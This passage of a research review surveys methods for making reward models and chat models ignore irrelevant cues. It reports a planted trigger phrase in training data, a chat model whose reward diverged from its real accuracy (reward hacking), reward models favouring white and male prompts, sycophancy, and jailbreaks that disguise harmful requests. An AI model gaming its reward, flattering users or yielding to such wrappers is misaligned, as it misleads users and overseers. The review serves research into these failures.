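In the clearest test of reliance on a cue, Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. At test time the phrase appeared at the same rate in both. The ordinary reward model scored 11.4 points lower than when trained on clean data, and CausalRM scored 1.7 points lower. The phrase contains no flattery, so it is better understood as a planted cue, like the made-up tokens that Bastings and colleagues used, although Yang and colleagues describe this as a test of flattery.

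It isn't clear why the split should separate cues from relevant features. The phrase predicts preferences in the training data, so the second scorer could use it, and training should therefore push it out of the second part and into the first. Nothing in the pairs marks the phrase as irrelevant. The limit on information may protect CausalRM more than the split does. InfoRM, an earlier method with such a limit but no split, lost 4.0 points on the same test, so it had about three quarters of CausalRM's protection. This kind of limit can also discard a relevant feature that improves the prediction only slightly.

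Editing adds information that the original training pairs lack, because a person or model has judged which features matter. That judgement can be wrong, which is a risk for Crome because it relies on a language model to make it. CausalRM avoids this source of error but relies on the irrelevant cue being easier to discard than the relevant features. The tests of the two methods use different data and base models, so the results don't show which is better.

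### From benchmark scores to a trained chat model

Higher benchmark accuracy carries over fairly well to best-of-N selection, but it does not reliably predict the results of training a chat model on the scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reaches this conclusion for reward models in general, describing good accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for strong training.

Crome's paper tested only best-of-N selection, which leaves the chat model itself unchanged. Gemma-2-9B wrote the answers, Crome and RRM each picked one, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 4 answers to choose from, Crome's pick won 28.0% of comparisons and lost 14.1%. With 32, it won 45.5% and lost 22.0%. In both cases, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner, so the wider gap with 32 answers comes from fewer ties. On a safety test, Crome's picks also complied with harmful requests less often, while refusing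 harmless ones at a similar rate.

Yang and colleagues trained chat models on mathematics problems, where the final answer is either right or wrong. Each cell in the table gives accuracy first on problems from the training sources, then on problems from other sources. GoalRM is another method that changes the reward model's representation.

| Reward model | Picks the better solution | Chat model's answers correct after training |
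|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.9 / 80.0 |
| Ordinary | 67.9 / 83.0 | 67.8 / 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 / 82.2 | 72.5 / 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 / 82.5 | 48.0 / 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 / 85.6 | 74.0 / 89.6 |

CausalRM did best on both measures, which is good evidence for it. But InfoRM was within two points of the ordinary reward model at picking solutions, and the chat model trained on its scores got far worse at mathematics. That chat model's predicted reward and actual accuracy diverged sharply during training. GoalRM was no better than the ordinary reward model on problems from other sources, yet the chat model trained on its scores gained more than 5 points on those problems.

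*R-Align* (2026) found the same pattern with two reward models that had comparable benchmark scores. The researchers used each one to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one copy's scores on outside tests kept improving while the other's collapsed.

A likely reason is that the benchmark tests reward models on unsuitable answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only what the chat model currently writes, while benchmarks use fixed answers from elsewhere. When training rewards an unusual habit, the chat model produces more of it and moves further from anything in the benchmark. Best-of-N selection is safer because every candidate comes from the unchanged chat model, although a large enough N also turns up odd answers.

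The most direct evidence for data augmentation comes from REFORM. Pathmanathan and Huang trained chat models on its scores with two common methods, PPO and DPO. The answers were as readable as those from models trained with the ordinary reward model, and Gemini rated them slightly less harmful, though on one safety dataset. With both methods, the answers to each question became slightly less varied in meaning. The benchmark results from DynaCF and from Bharadwaj and colleagues don't show how a chat model trained on the corrected scores would behave.

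### Prompts that mention race or gender

A reward model can also respond to a cue in the question. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. A language model classified 1,737 of the pairs as cases where the difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as when someone asks how to reach a savings goal.

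Each answer that mentioned neither group was scored under both prompts of a pair. The same answer scored higher under the white prompt 69.0% of the time and under the male prompt 73.8% of the time. The average difference was about 0.24 in both cases.

That constant advantage doesn't affect training with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and compares their scores only with each other, so a bonus they all share cancels out. The smaller, harmful part is that answers scored higher under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO therefore rewards the chat model for tailoring its answers to the demographic group.

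The effect appeared in training when Demir and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had first trained on prompts that didn't mention people. The model's answers became more helpful, as measured by the reward model. But the gap between groups in its yes/no decisions about people widened, and three language models gave it lower scores for treating the groups alike.

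They tried four remedies:

- **Matching words.** Penalise differences between the next-word probabilities under the two prompts, much as Garg and colleagues penalised differences between a toxicity classifier's scores.
- **Averaging scores.** Score each answer under both prompts, after swapping words such as "she" and "he", and use the average.
- **Matching average scores.** Penalise a difference between the average score of the answers to one prompt and the average for the other.
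- **Matching average scores under the same prompt.** Do the same, but swap the group words so that both sets of answers can be scored under one prompt, and repeat under the other.

Matching words did well on the yes/no decisions but poorly on full answers. After this training, the model described a "male change management executive" in terms of ordinary duties, but described the female one as an "inclusion champion" with expertise in gender. The two answers began alike and then diverged, because small differences in each next word add up over a long text. Averaging has a different flaw, which is that it ranks an answer with scores of 10 and 2 above one with 5 and 5, although the second treats the prompts equally.

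Bradley-Terry training doesn't put scores from different prompts on a common scale, so the last remedy compares scores only within each prompt. Suppose answers written for women average 3.0 under the female prompt, and answers written for men average 2.4 under the same prompt once their words are swapped. The penalty is half the squared gap, or 0.18, plus the same quantity for the male prompt. This version got the highest ratings for full answers and about the same reward on unrelated prompts as ordinary GRPO.

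All four slowed the growth of bias, but the trained models still ended up more biased than the starting model. When the training data also included prompts where the group should matter, the gap in yes/no decisions ended as large as with ordinary GRPO, although the ratings of full answers were still better. Those ratings are noisy, since the three judging models showed only fair agreement after correcting for chance. The swap also misses names and other indirect signs of a person's group.

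### Consistency training for chat models

Consistency training needs neither a reward model nor a correct label. It teaches a chat model to answer a prompt that contains an irrelevant cue as it would answer the prompt without it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes the basic version:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. Record the chat model's own answer.
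3. Add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
4. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the prompt with the cue.

This is a label-preserving edit in which the model supplies the label. The recorded answer has to come from the model being trained, so that it doesn't learn the habits of an older or weaker model. But if its answer to the clean prompt is wrong, the training teaches it to repeat the mistake. Another version matches the network's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its written answers.

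An early study, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), tested nine biases that a prompt can introduce into a model's written reasoning. Training against one also reduced the other eight, whereas Garg and colleagues' remedies hardly carried over to new group terms. The method requires a version of the prompt without the bias, which doesn't always exist. For example, a multiple-choice question has to list its options in some order, so no version is free of order effects.

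*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures a model's remaining reliance on a cue as how often it gives the suggested answer with the cue minus how often it gives that answer without the cue. If a model answers B 10% of the time on its own and 40% of the time when the user suggests B, the result is 0.30. The subtraction matters because the model may sometimes have chosen the suggested answer anyway.

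The same approach applies to jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in a story or false instructions to get past a model's refusals. The wrapper is the irrelevant cue, and the model should base its answer on the request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) paired 100 direct harmful requests with disguised versions, trained the model to refuse both, and tested it on 100 other requests.

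Training for consistency can also make models more prone to agree with the user. *Position* (2026), which argues for more such training, cites an experiment where this happened in models that researchers had deliberately built to study that flaw.

A user's remark can also be relevant. A user who points out an arithmetic error gives the model a good reason to change its answer, but a model trained only to ignore such remarks may not change it. The title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes this problem. Garg and colleagues' penalty had a similar side effect on toxic comments. Demir and colleagues partly addressed the problem with mixed training, applying the matching penalty only where the group was irrelevant and training on the ordinary reward where it mattered. When answers should depend on the group, their quality stayed close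 to the starting model's, whereas it fell under ordinary GRPO. But with the last of the four remedies, the model did worse than with ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was to treat the groups differently.
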